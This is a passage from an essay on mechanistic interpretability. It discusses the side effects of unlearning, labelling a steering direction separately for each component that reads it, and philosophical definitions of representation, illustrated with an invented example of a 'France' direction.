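Erasure can likewise damage knowledge of neighbouring topics. After RMU, the Gemma model in Suslik and colleagues' study answered 46% of open questions about similar topics. Adding a more precise edit to the vectors for individual tokens raised this to 63.8%. The combined method also removed more recognition of the target topic, lowering multiple-choice accuracy from 43.4% to 29.9%, but accuracy on open questions about it rose from 7.3% to 12%. Because these methods alter a model's weights, the results show the risk of changing shared parts of a network but do not measure the side effects of steering.

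Part of the difficulty is that many tasks use the same components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models. With one identification method, switching off a task's own components reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than switching off another task's components. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. Steering, which pushes activity along one direction, might be more selective, because switching off whole components is a much cruder intervention.

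### Labelling by reader

An alternative is to label a direction separately for each reader. The first step is to list the components that could read the direction. An attention head counts as three possible readers, one for each of its query, key and value matrices.

The next step is to measure each reader's sensitivity, W_k v, where v is the direction and W_k contains the reader's weights. Researchers also need to measure how much activity varies across real inputs along the part of v that reaches the reader. Sensitivity alone would not reveal the false positive in the film-review example, where the reader would respond to a push along the patched direction even though the part it receives never varies in ordinary text.

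Researchers should then change the signal on one path at a time. In an artificial network, they can give one reader an altered copy of the vector while every other reader receives the original. This separates a direct effect from one that passes through another reader. Suppose the currency reader also receives the language reader's output, and pushing the shared vector by 2 units raises the currency reader's input by 0.8. If pushing only the language reader's copy by 2 units raises that input by 0.6, the direct path accounts for the remaining 0.2. The currency reader's direct gain is therefore 0.1 per unit, compared with a total gain of 0.4.

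The results for this invented example would look like this:

| Reader | Direct gain | Gain through another reader | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.9 | 0 | Favours a reply in French |
| Currency | 0.1 | 0.3 | Favours prices in euros, mostly because the reply is in French |
| Question detector | 0 | 0 | No label |

Finally, the researchers compare the labels and combine those that agree. Here the language and currency labels both concern France, so "France" could be the shared name, with the separate effects listed beneath it. They should also test combinations of paths, because the effects are not always additive. If either of two readers can trigger the same behaviour on its own, blocking one path at a time will make both seem unimportant.

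Checking every reader of every feature is a lot of work. If a layer has 30 layers above it, each with 32 attention heads, then 960 later heads could read its features, or 2,880 readers if we count queries, keys and values separately. With 16,000 features, there are about 46 million pairs to check, before we include the MLP neurons. Researchers could use the weights to find the strongest connections and run experiments only on those, but they might miss many weak readers whose combined effect is large.

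The readers also need names, which may be no easier to choose than names for directions. An MLP block that matters for every task has no obvious description. Individual neurons are more specific, according to Li and Subramani, but which ones matter varies too much from one example to the next. Averaged across a task's examples, typically only about 4% of the neurons important for one example were also important for at least half of the examples.

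### Representation as recovery or use

Labelling a direction by its reader assumes that the direction's downstream effects are relevant to what it represents. Several recent papers propose definitions relevant to this assumption.

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, define representation by what a readout can recover. If h is an activity pattern, s is a signal and π is the chosen readout, then

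h represents s if and only if π(h) = s

A pattern can therefore represent different things under different readouts. In the two-neuron example with firing rates of 5 and 3, the pattern represents 8 if π adds the rates and 2 if π subtracts them. Many patterns can also represent the same thing. If π adds the rates, 6 and 2 also represent 8.

The definition allows for mistakes. If π is a person's report, and the person sees a rope but reports a snake, the brain activity represents a snake even though a rope caused it. This error is hard to explain with a definition based only on causes.

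But π need not be a reader that exists in the system. Onoo and colleagues used a search for the image whose activations best matched a given pattern. They added noise to the activations of VGG19, an image-recognition network, until their correlation with the original activations fell to 0.3. The search could still recover the image from the lower and middle layers with a correlation above 0.9. This shows how much information survives the noise, but no component of VGG19 carries out such a search. By this definition, the noisy pattern represents the original image even if the next layer responds to it quite differently than to the original pattern.

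Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, give more weight to the readers. They argue that correlation alone cannot determine what a state represents. A state that usually occurs in response to dogs, but sometimes in response to horses in poor light, correlates better with "dog or horse in poor light" than with "dog". To call the response to a horse an error, we need to know what the state is for, which depends partly on the downstream systems that use it. Landau and Keren associate this emphasis with Nicholas Shea, although Burnston reads Shea as denying that a signal's content depends on its readers.

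Their proposal fits with labelling a feature by its readers, but it leaves open whether a feature with two uses also has two contents, as consumer theories may imply. A table of gains can't settle this, so researchers would do better to present reader labels as descriptions of the feature's effects than as a list of its contents.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "feature". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use it both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge. The first is a vehicle and the second is a content. If we find that one direction has three readers, we have learned something about the vehicle, which could still have one content, several or none.

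### When one label is enough

A single label is shorter and easier to search for, takes much less work to produce, and is often accurate. For example, swapping two country directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed several kinds of answer as you would expect from the countries' names, so a separate label for each reader would add little here.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined 100 features by hand and found similar labels for 41, which also supports using one name in many cases. But they included only features whose labels had passed both tests, so the proportion may be lower among features in general. They also compared inputs with the final output, so two readers could still differ in ways that the output did not reveal.

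The choice of label also depends on its purpose. Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true division into parts, and suggest judging divisions by how well they help people explain, predict and control the model. Someone who wants to find texts about France may need only an input label, but to make the model reply in French, they need to know which readers will respond and what else will change.

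A label also can't be more precise than the tests behind it. If every text about France in the data set is also in French, analysing those texts can't show whether the direction follows the country or the language. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

A practical compromise is to keep one short name and list the effects researchers have tested. For the invented direction, the entry might read, "France: active in texts about France; raises the chance of a reply in French; may change currencies at high strength; effects on other readers unknown." The entry is still short, and anyone who wants to steer with the direction can see what to check first.
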